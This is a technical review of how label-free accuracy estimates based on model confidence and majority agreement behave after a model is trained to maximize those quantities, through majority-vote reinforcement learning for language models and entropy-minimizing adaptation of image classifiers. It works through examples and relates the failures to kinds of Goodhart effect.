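# Confidence and majority agreement as accuracy estimates after a model is trained to maximize them

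## How confidence and agreement are used to estimate accuracy without labels

Accuracy estimation without labels is the task of predicting how often a model is right on new data when the correct answers are unavailable. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a practitioner who wants to use an X-ray classifier at a new hospital. Models often lose accuracy when the data change even slightly, so the classifier's score on its original test set is not a reliable estimate of its accuracy there, and paying doctors to label new scans is expensive. The practitioner can still run the model on the unlabeled scans. An accuracy signal is a quantity computed from the model's output on such data that predicts how often the model is right.

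Most signals used to estimate accuracy without labels are based on confidence or agreement. Confidence is the probability a model gives its own output, or a summary of such probabilities. An image classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its classes, and its confidence in its prediction is the probability it gives the top class. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal probability, so low entropy means high confidence. Agreement is the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that match the most frequent answer. If a language model answers a question ten times and seven of the answers are 42, its agreement on that question is 0.7.

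Several training methods now maximize these same quantities, and they are attractive because they also need no labels. But such training raises confidence or agreement by design, so it is unclear how well a high value still indicates accuracy afterwards.

### Why calibration makes an estimate possible

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate at every confidence level. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are right. If a model is calibrated on the new data, its mean confidence equals its accuracy and requires no labels to compute. The two are equal because accuracy matches confidence within each group of equally confident predictions, so their averages over all the groups also match. Guillory and colleagues start from this identity, but note that modern neural networks are often miscalibrated and that their mean confidence tends to be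 too high.

Agreement has a similar justification. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained the same network several times with different random seeds or different data and compared the copies on unlabeled images. Two copies disagreed about as often as each one was wrong. For networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the average error was 33.6% and the average disagreement 34.8% when the copies differed in both seed and data. When only the starting weights differed, disagreement was slightly lower than the error, at 30.7% against 33.7%.

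Their explanation is again calibration, this time of the copies as a group. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and consider only the images on which a share q of the copies vote "cat". Two copies drawn at random disagree on these images with probability 2q(1−q). If the group is calibrated, a share q of the images really are cats. A random copy errs with probability 1−q on the cats and q on the dogs, so the overall error is also 2q(1−q). With q = 0.8, both disagreement and error are 32%. Jiang and colleagues remark that the argument also works for a single calibrated model if its answers are drawn at random from its own probabilities, which is how language models usually produce answers. The disagreement rate equals the error of a single drawn answer, not of the majority vote. In the example, a single vote is right 68% of the time, while the majority vote is right 80% of the time,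 which equals its share of the votes.

Nobody can verify the calibration condition on new data without labels, as Jiang and colleagues concede. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that a group's calibration can deteriorate as its members disagree more, which is when one would want the estimate. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change in the data. For example, the same unlabeled scans could result from a hospital seeing different patients or from a disease becoming more common, and the same classifier can have different error rates in the two cases. Every estimator therefore depends on an assumption about what has changed and what has stayed the same.

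### The estimators

The simplest method, average confidence, takes the model's mean confidence on the new data as the estimated accuracy. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) credits it to Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. The method needs no labeled data, and its estimate is accurate to the extent that the model is calibrated.

Guillory and colleagues introduced difference of confidences (DoC), which uses a labeled set from the original data to correct for overconfidence. It estimates accuracy on the new data by taking the accuracy on the labeled set and subtracting the drop in mean confidence from that set to the new data. This assumes that the model is overconfident by about the same amount on both. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) adds a version with a separate correction for each class.

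Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, also needs labeled original data. It gives each example a score, either confidence or negative entropy, and finds the threshold at which the share of labeled examples scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The estimated accuracy on the new data is the share of new examples that score above the same threshold. ATC uses the scores only to determine which side of the threshold each example falls on.

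Researchers compare estimators by running them on many datasets whose labels are known but withheld from the estimators. They report the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true accuracy. Guillory and colleagues did this for 12 image classifiers on natural changes to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Assuming no loss of accuracy gave a mean absolute error of 23 percentage points. Average confidence reduced the error to 9.2 points. DoC reduced it to 7.2, or to 5.0 with a regression fitted on artificially corrupted images. Garg and colleagues compared more methods after applying temperature scaling, which rescales a model's probabilities using a single constant fitted on labeled data.

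| Estimator | Estimated accuracy on the new data | Error on ImageNet, natural changes | Error on LIVING-17, unfamiliar subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean confidence | 6.0 | 26.1 |
| DoC | Accuracy on labeled data minus the drop in mean confidence | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| Disagreement between two models | 1 minus the rate of disagreement | 6.2 | 23.5 |
| ATC, with negative entropy | Share of examples above the threshold | 0.8 | 11.4 |

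The errors are in percentage points. LIVING-17 regroups ImageNet so that the new images show subgroups of each class that were absent from training. Even the best method is off by 11 points on it. Much of the respectable result for average confidence on ImageNet comes from temperature scaling alone, which changes none of the model's predictions. Without it, the error was 18.1 points. In all these tests, the classifier stayed fixed while the data changed. The estimators were designed for that situation, and their good results were obtained in it.

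Measuring disagreement between models takes more compute, because it requires training a second model. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing a model with copies of itself that have random parts switched off.

For language models, the usual counterpart is agreement among sampled answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed improving answers by sampling several chains of reasoning and returning the answer that most of them reach. Later work used the size of that majority as a signal. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats it as a measure of how strongly a model favors its answer, not the probability that the answer is correct, though it tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

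### Level and ranking

An accuracy signal can be wrong in its level or its ranking. Its level is right when its average over a dataset equals the true accuracy, and its ranking is right when correct answers receive higher values than incorrect ones, whatever the average.

Suppose a model answers ten new questions and gets five right. Its confidence is 0.95 on each right answer and 0.85 on each wrong one. Its mean confidence is therefore 0.90, which overestimates its accuracy of 0.50 by 40 percentage points. But its confidence still ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a threshold of 0.9 would select only the right answers.

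Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. To compute it, one groups predictions with similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the group at 0.95 has accuracy 1, a gap of 0.05, and the group at 0.85 has accuracy 0, a gap of 0.85, so the ECE is 0.45. This is larger than the 0.40 gap between overall mean confidence and overall accuracy, because in the ECE underconfidence in one group cannot cancel overconfidence in another. A low ECE therefore guarantees that overall mean confidence is close to overall accuracy, but the converse does not hold.

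AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher signal value than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example it is 1. A value of 0.5 means the signal gives no information about which answers are right. AUROC ignores the size of the numbers, so it can stay high when ECE is poor, as *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes. Conversely, a model that reports 0.5 on all ten questions has the right level and an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence can't help pick out the wrong answers.

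The estimators depend on these two properties to different degrees. Suppose the same model answered ten older, labeled questions, getting eight right with confidence 0.95 and two wrong with confidence 0.85. Its accuracy on them was 0.80 and its mean confidence was 0.93. On the new questions, DoC gives 0.80 − (0.93 − 0.90) = 0.77, which is still 27 points too high. ATC sets its threshold between 0.85 and 0.95. Half of the new answers are above it, so ATC gives 0.50, which is correct. It succeeds because confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones and because the values for each group have not changed since the threshold was set.

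### How good the signals are in current language models

Studies commonly find that language models are overconfident, but that their confidence still helps rank correct answers above wrong ones. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured five open-weight language models on seven tasks. On classification tasks they used the probability of the chosen label. On open questions they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". Averaged over the tasks, AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, and ECE between 0.11 and 0.26. In a preregistered study of 11 models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) also found that confidence exceeds accuracy on average. Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration, since the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) is not the best calibrated.

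In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its probability of settling each one. Of the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, the model settled nine, or 10.3%, but its mean stated probability was 61.7%. The model was overconfident in every band of probability, so the ECE was 0.513, about the difference between the two averages. But the AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures rated at 0.75 or higher included four of the nine successes, so the ratings would have helped someone decide where to use computing time. There were only nine successes, and the model stated these forecasts in words before attempting the conjectures, so they may not behave like token probabilities.

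Agreement seems to be a weaker indicator of accuracy on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 sampled answers from the GPT-4.1 family. The rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve settings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 had a mean agreement of 0.89 but a majority accuracy of only 0.48. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower agreement (0.82) and similar accuracy (0.52), but its agreement was more strongly correlated with correctness (0.35, against 0.20 for GPT-4.1). Ding explains that when most agreement scores are near the maximum, they vary too little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones well. On four sets of financial questions, Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found that 60% of all wrong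 answers had a consistency of 0.8 or more, so agreement alone cannot flag those errors.

These figures serve as a baseline for models not trained on their own confidence or agreement. The baseline is imperfect because other training seems to affect calibration, and Xie and colleagues point out that nearly all modern language models go through reinforcement learning as a last stage of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) grouped sampled answers by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as confidence. By this measure, base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with later instruction tuning by reinforcement learning were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

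### The same quantity as a measurement and as an objective

Entropy minimization updates a model on unlabeled inputs so that its predictions become more confident. If a classifier gives an image 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, an update might change these to 0.7 and 0.3, whatever the true label is. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea behind Tent, a widely used version from 2020, to the observation that images with low-entropy predictions are more often classified correctly. Tent makes low entropy the training goal. This improves classifiers on corrupted images for a while, but accuracy declines after many more steps.

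In reinforcement learning for language models, the model samples a group of complete answers, called rollouts, to each question during training. A program gives each rollout a reward, and the update makes rollouts with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. In the standard form, the program checks each answer against the known correct answer (a correctness reward). When there is no known correct answer, the reward can be computed from the model's own outputs or probabilities (an intrinsic reward). *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts intrinsic rewards into two families. The first rewards confidence, for example low entropy or high self-certainty, which is the average divergence of the next-token distributions from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The second rewards agreement. For example, test-time reinforcement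 learning (TTRL) treats the majority answer as correct without checking it (a pseudo-label) and rewards each rollout that matches it.

Suppose five of eight rollouts give the answer 12. The agreement of 5/8 suggests that the model is fairly unsure. Training with agreement as the objective rewards those five rollouts and makes 12 more frequent, whether or not it is right. He et al. state the assumption behind these rewards, which is that consistency across samples correlates with correctness. Accuracy estimators rely on the same assumption, but they leave the model unchanged, whereas training acts directly on consistency. Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

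How the estimates fail depends on whether training distorts the level of confidence or its ranking of right answers above wrong ones. If training raised confidence on the ten new questions to 0.999 for the five right answers and 0.995 for the five wrong ones, the ranking would still be perfect, but average confidence would give an accuracy of 99.7%, and ATC with its old threshold would give 100%. Refitting the threshold on new labeled data would fix ATC, because a threshold between 0.995 and 0.999 still separates right answers from wrong ones. If training raised all ten values to exactly 1, no threshold or rescaling could separate them.

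Training can improve a model even as it makes average confidence a worse estimate of accuracy. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% while mean confidence rises from 65% to 95%, the model is better, but the error of average confidence has grown from 5 points to 25. Press and colleagues removed from the adaptation data every image that the classifier initially got right, so that it became more confident only on images it had misclassified. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.5%, compared with 12.4% when all images were included. Entropy minimization can therefore improve accuracy even when the model's initial predictions on the training images are wrong.

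Confidence can also become a worse estimate of accuracy when it was never the training objective. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B with correctness rewards on mathematics. Its reasoning became more accurate, but its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362. Some of the miscalibration that follows training on confidence or agreement may therefore come from reinforcement learning itself, so researchers need a comparison run with correctness rewards before they attribute it to the objective.

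## What majority-vote training does to agreement, worked through on a small example

Majority-vote training, of which TTRL is the standard example, directly raises agreement. A short calculation shows how fast agreement rises and what happens to accuracy as it does.

### The update for a single question

He and colleagues start from the usual objective in reinforcement learning for language models, maximizing the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The known exact solution multiplies the probability of every rollout by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

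The reward is 1 for rollouts that end in the majority answer and 0 for all others. The solution therefore multiplies the probability of every majority rollout by e^(1/β) before rescaling. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, one full update changes it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The new odds, p′/(1 − p′), are e^(1/β) times the old odds, p/(1 − p), so each full update adds 1/β to the log-odds of the majority answer. The update does not depend on which answer is correct, so with β = 1, a majority answer at 0.60 rises to 0.80 whether it is right or wrong. The probabilities of all the other answers shrink by a common factor, so a correct answer in the minority loses probability.

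### Where repeated updates lead

A real training run does not solve this problem exactly in each iteration. It takes one gradient step and then draws new rollouts from the changed model. He and colleagues argue that such a step leaves the majority answer's probability somewhere between p and p′. They then prove a convergence theorem under two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the majority answer is the same in every iteration.
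- **Effective learning:** the probability of the majority answer rises in every iteration.

Under these assumptions the probability converges geometrically to 1, so the model ends up giving its initial majority answer every time. The rollouts that lead to this answer keep their relative probabilities, so the final model behaves like the original with the rollouts that lead to other answers removed.

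The effective learning condition is slightly too weak as stated, because a probability can rise in every iteration and still level off at 0.8. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition that each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to p′. The rate in the theorem, a factor of e^(−1/β) per iteration, applies only if every step covers the whole distance.

To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four math problems from MATH-500, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answers began with between 7% and 15% of the rollouts and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps, and none lost its majority. But the log-odds, calculated from the reported shares, did not rise at a constant rate. On all four problems, they rose most between steps 10 and 20. The formula seems to describe the direction and end point of training better than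 its pace.

### Three kinds of question

Suppose a test set has three kinds of question:

- On 40% of the questions, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9.
- On 30%, it gives the right answer with probability 0.6.
- On the other 30%, it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5 and the right answer with probability 0.3.

The accuracy of a single sampled answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.63. Mean agreement, measured with many samples, is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.69. Before training, agreement therefore overestimates accuracy by 6 percentage points, which would be decent for an estimator that needs no labels. The table shows the results of the exact update with β = 1.

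| Full updates | Right answer that starts at 0.9 | Right answer that starts at 0.6 | Wrong answer that starts at 0.5 | Accuracy | Mean agreement | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.803 | 0.731 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.917 | 0.881 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 28 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 30 |

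The model has improved by 7 points, but someone who relied on agreement would think it had improved by 31. Subtracting the original 6-point error would hardly help, since the corrected estimate would still be 0.91 after three updates.

The whole increase in the error comes from the questions with a wrong initial majority, where accuracy falls from 0.3 to zero while agreement rises from 0.5 to 1. On the other questions, accuracy and agreement rise together. In the limit, agreement is 1 everywhere and accuracy equals the share of questions whose initial majority was right, so the final error equals the share whose initial majority was wrong. If every initial majority were right, training would make agreement a perfect estimate of accuracy. If the test set contained only the third kind of question, agreement would still reach 1 while accuracy fell to zero.

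The majority answer is correct on the same 70% of questions before training and after any number of updates. The improvement in the table comes entirely from single sampled answers becoming as accurate as the majority vote already was. Meanwhile, the error of mean agreement as an estimate of the majority's accuracy has grown from 1 percentage point to 30.

### The ranking survives but becomes unreadable

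After three updates, the level of agreement is badly wrong, but the ranking of questions by agreement is unchanged. Each update adds the same 1/β to every question's log-odds, so a question that starts above another stays above it. In the example, every question with a right majority ranks above every question with a wrong one, so the AUROC of the exact probabilities for telling right majorities from wrong ones is 1 before training and after any finite number of updates.

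In practice, we can only measure agreement from a limited number of samples. After three updates, 32 samples are unanimous on 84% of the questions that started at 0.9, on 35% of those that started at 0.6 and on 21% of those with a wrong majority, so measured agreement still provides some information about accuracy. After ten updates, the majority answer's probabilities in the three groups are about 0.999995, 0.99997 and 0.99995. Even on the questions with a wrong majority, 32 samples are then unanimous 99.85% of the time. Nearly all questions tie at an agreement of 1, so the AUROC of measured agreement is about 0.5005.

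Drawing more samples would not be a practical remedy. Seeing one dissenting answer would take about 22,000 samples on average for a question with a wrong majority, and 33,000 for a question that started at 0.6. Telling the two apart reliably would take more than a million samples per question. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with just a letter, one can read the probability of each letter directly from the model instead of sampling. This does not work when the model reasons at length first, because the probability of an answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that leads to it.

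These conclusions about ranking are inferences from applying He and colleagues' formula to invented numbers. In a real network, the ranking can change. Among the four MATH-500 problems, the one with the second-highest majority share at the start had the highest after 50 steps, and the two lowest also changed places. Part of this may be chance, since at the end only 2 to 15 of the 1,024 answers to each problem differed from the majority. But each problem had its own training run, and a network may not respond equally fast to training on different problems.

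### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

The formula also assumes that the vote always finds the model's most probable answer, but a small group of rollouts can miss it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide the errors of majority voting into population-majority bias, where the model's most probable answer is wrong, and finite-rollout variation, where the majority in the sample differs from the most probable answer.

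Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the right one with probability ρ, and the majority is taken over m votes. The probability that the vote fails to select the more probable answer is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which falls quickly as m grows. If the more probable answer is right, the same bound applies to the probability of a wrong pseudo-label. If the more probable answer is wrong, the pseudo-label is right only when the vote fails to select that answer.

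Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and there are 33 votes. The bound on the probability that the majority is right is exp(−2 × 33 × 0.04), or about 0.07, so the majority is wrong at least 93% of the time. The exact binomial probability that it is wrong is 99.2%. With three votes, that probability would be 78%, so extra votes make a wrong pseudo-label more likely on this question. On a question where the right answer has probability 0.6, going from three votes to 33 cuts the chance of a wrong pseudo-label from 35% to 12%.

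Agreement can help detect only one of these errors because it indicates how likely another sample is to produce the same majority. That majority can be stable and still wrong if the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues therefore treat agreement as a proxy for stability under resampling, and note that identifying a wrong population majority generally requires outside supervision. In the example, the population majority is wrong on the third kind of question, and taking more votes would not reveal this.

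One of their training runs is close to the worst case. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on the 2025 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout, yet mean agreement rose steadily toward 1 while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The model had little accuracy to lose, but using its final agreement to estimate accuracy would have given a nearly perfect score. The run used preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so the rise in agreement does not depend on the exact update in the formula.

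### How early sampling noise can pick the winner

Wang and colleagues analyze one update at a time, with the model held fixed. Over many updates, chance has a lasting effect, because an accidental majority changes the model that produces the next votes. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often this changes the outcome. They count a question as locked into an answer once that answer's probability first reaches 0.95.

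Suppose two answers are nearly tied and ahead of all others. If one gets ahead by chance, it is more likely to be the majority answer in the next group of rollouts, so its lead tends to grow. Once the lead is large, noise in a few votes can no longer reverse it. The result therefore depends mostly on the first updates, when the lead is still small, even though the answer locks in much later.

The lock-in law gives the probability that the initial runner-up wins. Let g be the log of the ratio of the two leading probabilities, and let η be the effective step size, which sets how far one update moves g. For small steps, the runner-up's probability of winning is approximately the chance that a normal random variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ√η exceeds g. The constant σ adds up the noise of the votes over the race, weighting early votes most, and can be computed from the starting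 probabilities and the number of votes.

Suppose the two leading answers have probabilities 0.41 and 0.39, and a third has the remaining 0.20. Then g is 0.05 and, with eight votes per update, σ is about 0.46. The runner-up wins about 14% of the time at a step size of 0.01 and about 37% of the time at 0.1. In the ideal model, the answer at 0.41 always wins. Majority stability is therefore a reasonable assumption when one answer clearly leads, but not when two answers are nearly tied.

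The simple law assumes that each answer's score can be adjusted separately. In a network, the answers share parameters, so an update that lowers a trailing answer's score also lowers the score of whichever leader is more closely coupled to it. Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover, and it can decide which answer wins when the leaders are close. Without spillover, the law predicted real training very poorly, and fitting the outcomes required multiplying the step size by 12 to 40.

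They therefore tested versions that include spillover. For each of three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they chose 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Before training, they measured how an update to one answer would move the others, and used these measurements to simulate the race. The resulting forecasts were more accurate than those of a logistic regression fitted to the outcomes afterwards. The simulation's forecasts ranked the questions well, but their probabilities were not calibrated. A formula that replaces the simulation did about as well when no third answer joined the two leaders.

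Lock-in appears to be permanent. Hwang and colleagues continued training some sets of questions for 300 steps, and no other answer later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in. Chance can also correct an error, since for one of the models, the right answer started in second place behind a wrong one on 113 of the 500 questions. A question that started with an agreement of 0.9 and one decided by chance both end at 0.95 or higher, so the final agreement can't be used to tell them apart. The experiments covered only single-letter answers and did not include long reasoning or the penalty for moving away from the current model.

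### Questions that share parameters

So far each question has been treated separately, but training normally updates one network on many questions. Hwang and colleagues also trained sets of 2 to 64 questions together. In sets of 64, the initial leader won on 68% of the questions, compared with 83% when the same questions did not share parameters. Updates for one question can therefore change the answer to another, which makes the initial leader a less reliable predictor of the final answer.

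Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for how majority-vote training can push all questions to the same answer. Ding's mathematical model has many questions, each with two possible answers. The log-odds between a question's answers depend on one parameter specific to that question and one shared by all questions. The shared parameter could represent a preference for a certain number or format. With N questions, each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives all of it.

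With three votes per question, a shared push toward one answer grows while the model is undecided, with answer probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks outside this range. Each question leaves the range as the model becomes more certain of its answer, but this takes longer when there are more questions. Above a critical number of questions, the shared push has time to overturn the model's preferences on individual questions, and every question gets the same answer. Agreement then goes to 1, and accuracy falls to the share of questions for which that answer is right.

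This mechanism would explain why majority-vote training can fail on large sets of questions even though it is stable on small ones, as He and colleagues observed. Ding supports it with simulations and with experiments on a small Transformer, the type of network used for language models. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented the collapse, and restoring it caused the collapse. But forecasts based on the network's initial state underestimated how often it would collapse, so the theory can't yet reliably predict how many questions are safe for a real model.

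In the worked example, the majority answer stays right on 70% of the questions throughout training. This is not guaranteed when the questions share parameters. In an extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions once, then made 1,024 updates with the rewards fixed. Agreement reached 1.0, and accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. This does not contradict the formula, because the formula covers only the questions used in training, and He and colleagues used the competition problems only for evaluation. The test shows that training can destroy abilities outside the training questions while agreement reaches its maximum.

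### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four kinds:

- **Regressional:** the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting high values of the proxy also selects for noise.
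- **Extremal:** optimization leads to unusual values of the proxy, where the old relationship does not hold.
- **Causal:** an intervention to raise the proxy breaks its connection to the goal.
- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals causes the relationship to collapse.

Majority-vote training fits the causal kind best. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* says that a causal effect goes away if one selects cases where the proxy is already high instead of intervening to raise it. In the worked example, the untrained questions with an agreement of 0.9 also have an accuracy of 0.9, so agreement estimates accuracy without error. When three updates raise agreement to 0.97, accuracy is 0.70. Real models do not pass this test as cleanly. GPT-4.1's agreement on GPQA Diamond far exceeded its accuracy, although it has no known training on its own votes. Some overestimation is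 therefore present before majority-vote training, which adds to it.

Manheim and Garrabrant also divide causal effects by where the intervention happens, and two of their cases apply here. In metric manipulation, someone changes only the proxy, as when a teacher alters students' grades. This describes the majority answer, whose accuracy stays at 0.70 while agreement rises. In a shared-cause intervention, someone changes a factor that affects both the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills and scores on two tests become less closely related. This fits the accuracy of a single sampled answer better, because concentrating the model's answers changes both agreement and accuracy. They note that such an intervention need not make the overall outcome worse, and the model does improve in the worked example.

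The extremal kind fits only partly. A mean agreement of 0.97 is unusual for a test set whose mean agreement was 0.69 before training. But individual questions with agreement near 1 are common before training, and in the example, high agreement before training indicates a right answer. The problem is more that training has pushed all questions toward these values than that the values are extreme.

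*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead treats causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart, and predicts that the two will look similar in experiments where a language model maximizes the score of a separately trained reward model. Under regressional Goodhart, a higher proxy value still indicates a better option on average, and one can correct the overestimate if the relationship between the proxy and the true value is known. With majority-vote training, however, nearly all measured values in the worked example are 1 after ten updates, so almost no differences remain to show which options are better.

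*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial" only for cases where a model actively manipulates the proxy. The update formula raises agreement without any such strategy, so the increase doesn't need an adversarial explanation.

For regressional effects, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimizing one proxy and estimating the true value with a second one whose errors are independent. When the effect is causal, the second proxy must also be one that training does not change. Token-level confidence may not meet this condition after majority-vote training, because it comes from the same output distribution that the training concentrates.

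## Image classifiers adapted by entropy minimization: accuracy estimates measured before and after failure

Entropy minimization on image classifiers is an older way to train a model on its own unlabeled test data than majority-vote training, which is recent. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as parts of one field. In 2024, Lee and colleagues tested several accuracy estimators on classifiers that were being adapted by entropy minimization and related methods. The adaptation improved the classifier in some runs and ruined it in others, so their results show how the estimators compare in both cases.

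### How Tent works

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, applied entropy minimization to a classifier's normalization layers only. These bring each channel of the network's internal features to a standard mean and spread, then multiply the result by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Tent changes them in two ways:

- It computes the mean and spread from the new images and discards the values from the original training.
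- It adjusts the scales and shifts by gradient descent, to lower the average entropy of the predictions on the current batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest of the network stays fixed. (Other methods update more of the network or, for image-text models such as CLIP, the prompt.) The model classifies each batch before updating on it, so an update affects only later batches.

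If Tent could adjust each prediction separately, it could reach zero entropy by giving all the probability to the class it already ranked highest. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues prevent this by adjusting only a few parameters, which all images in a batch share. But another trivial solution remains, because a model that assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty also has zero entropy.

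Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that adaptation usually lowered both entropy and the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the true labels. But across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, so the size of the fall in entropy indicated little about how much the model had improved.

Tent reduced the error rate on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 40.8% to 14.3%. Most of this reduction came from recomputing the means and spreads, which alone brought the error down to 17.3%. In one of the original tests, however, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues used Tent to adapt a classifier of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

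### One corruption at a time, or fifteen in a row

Lee and colleagues used three benchmarks, CIFAR10-C, CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Each applies 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to standard test images. They used a ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, and the most severe version of each corruption.

The model restarts from its original weights for each corruption in the single setting and keeps adapting through all 15 corruptions in the continual setting. Before each update, every estimator estimates the model's accuracy on the next batch of 64 images, and the reported error is the mean absolute error over the batches. Part of this error is due to chance, since a model that is right 80% of the time has an accuracy on 64 images that differs from 80% by about 4 percentage points on average. An error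 of 4 or 5 points is therefore already good.

The table shows the error of average confidence as an estimate of accuracy, in percentage points, for Tent and three other methods that minimize entropy. EATA and SAR skip images with very uncertain predictions, and SoTTA updates on a class-balanced selection of images with confident predictions.

| Method | CIFAR10-C, single | CIFAR10-C, continual | CIFAR100-C, single | CIFAR100-C, continual | ImageNet-C, single | ImageNet-C, continual |
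|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 6.3 | 41.1 | 17.3 | 58.3 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| EATA | 4.8 | 15.4 | 27.9 | 76.6 | 21.1 | 20.2 |
| SAR | 5.2 | 5.2 | 24.6 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 21.9 |
| SoTTA | 5.0 | 4.4 | 24.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 | 19.7 |

Under Tent, average confidence estimated accuracy well on CIFAR10-C in the single setting but was useless in the continual setting. The continual result had a standard deviation of 11.7 points across the three random seeds.

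The errors of around 20 points on ImageNet-C probably have a different cause. Lee and colleagues applied temperature scaling with a temperature of 2, which worked best on CIFAR10-C but seems to lower confidence too much when there are more classes. Confidence that is too low would explain why the error under Tent on ImageNet-C was 34.9 points for changes in brightness, which the model handled best, and only 9.5 for changes in contrast, where it was rarely right.

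### How the estimates changed as the model failed

The failure on continual CIFAR100-C developed over several corruptions. The next table gives the errors of four estimators over the run with Tent, in percentage points. "Successive versions" uses the agreement between the model and its version from before the latest update. "Clean images" uses the adapted model's accuracy on 1,000 labeled images from the original data. AETTA is Lee and colleagues' own method.

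| Corruption and its place in the sequence | Average confidence | Successive versions | Clean images | AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
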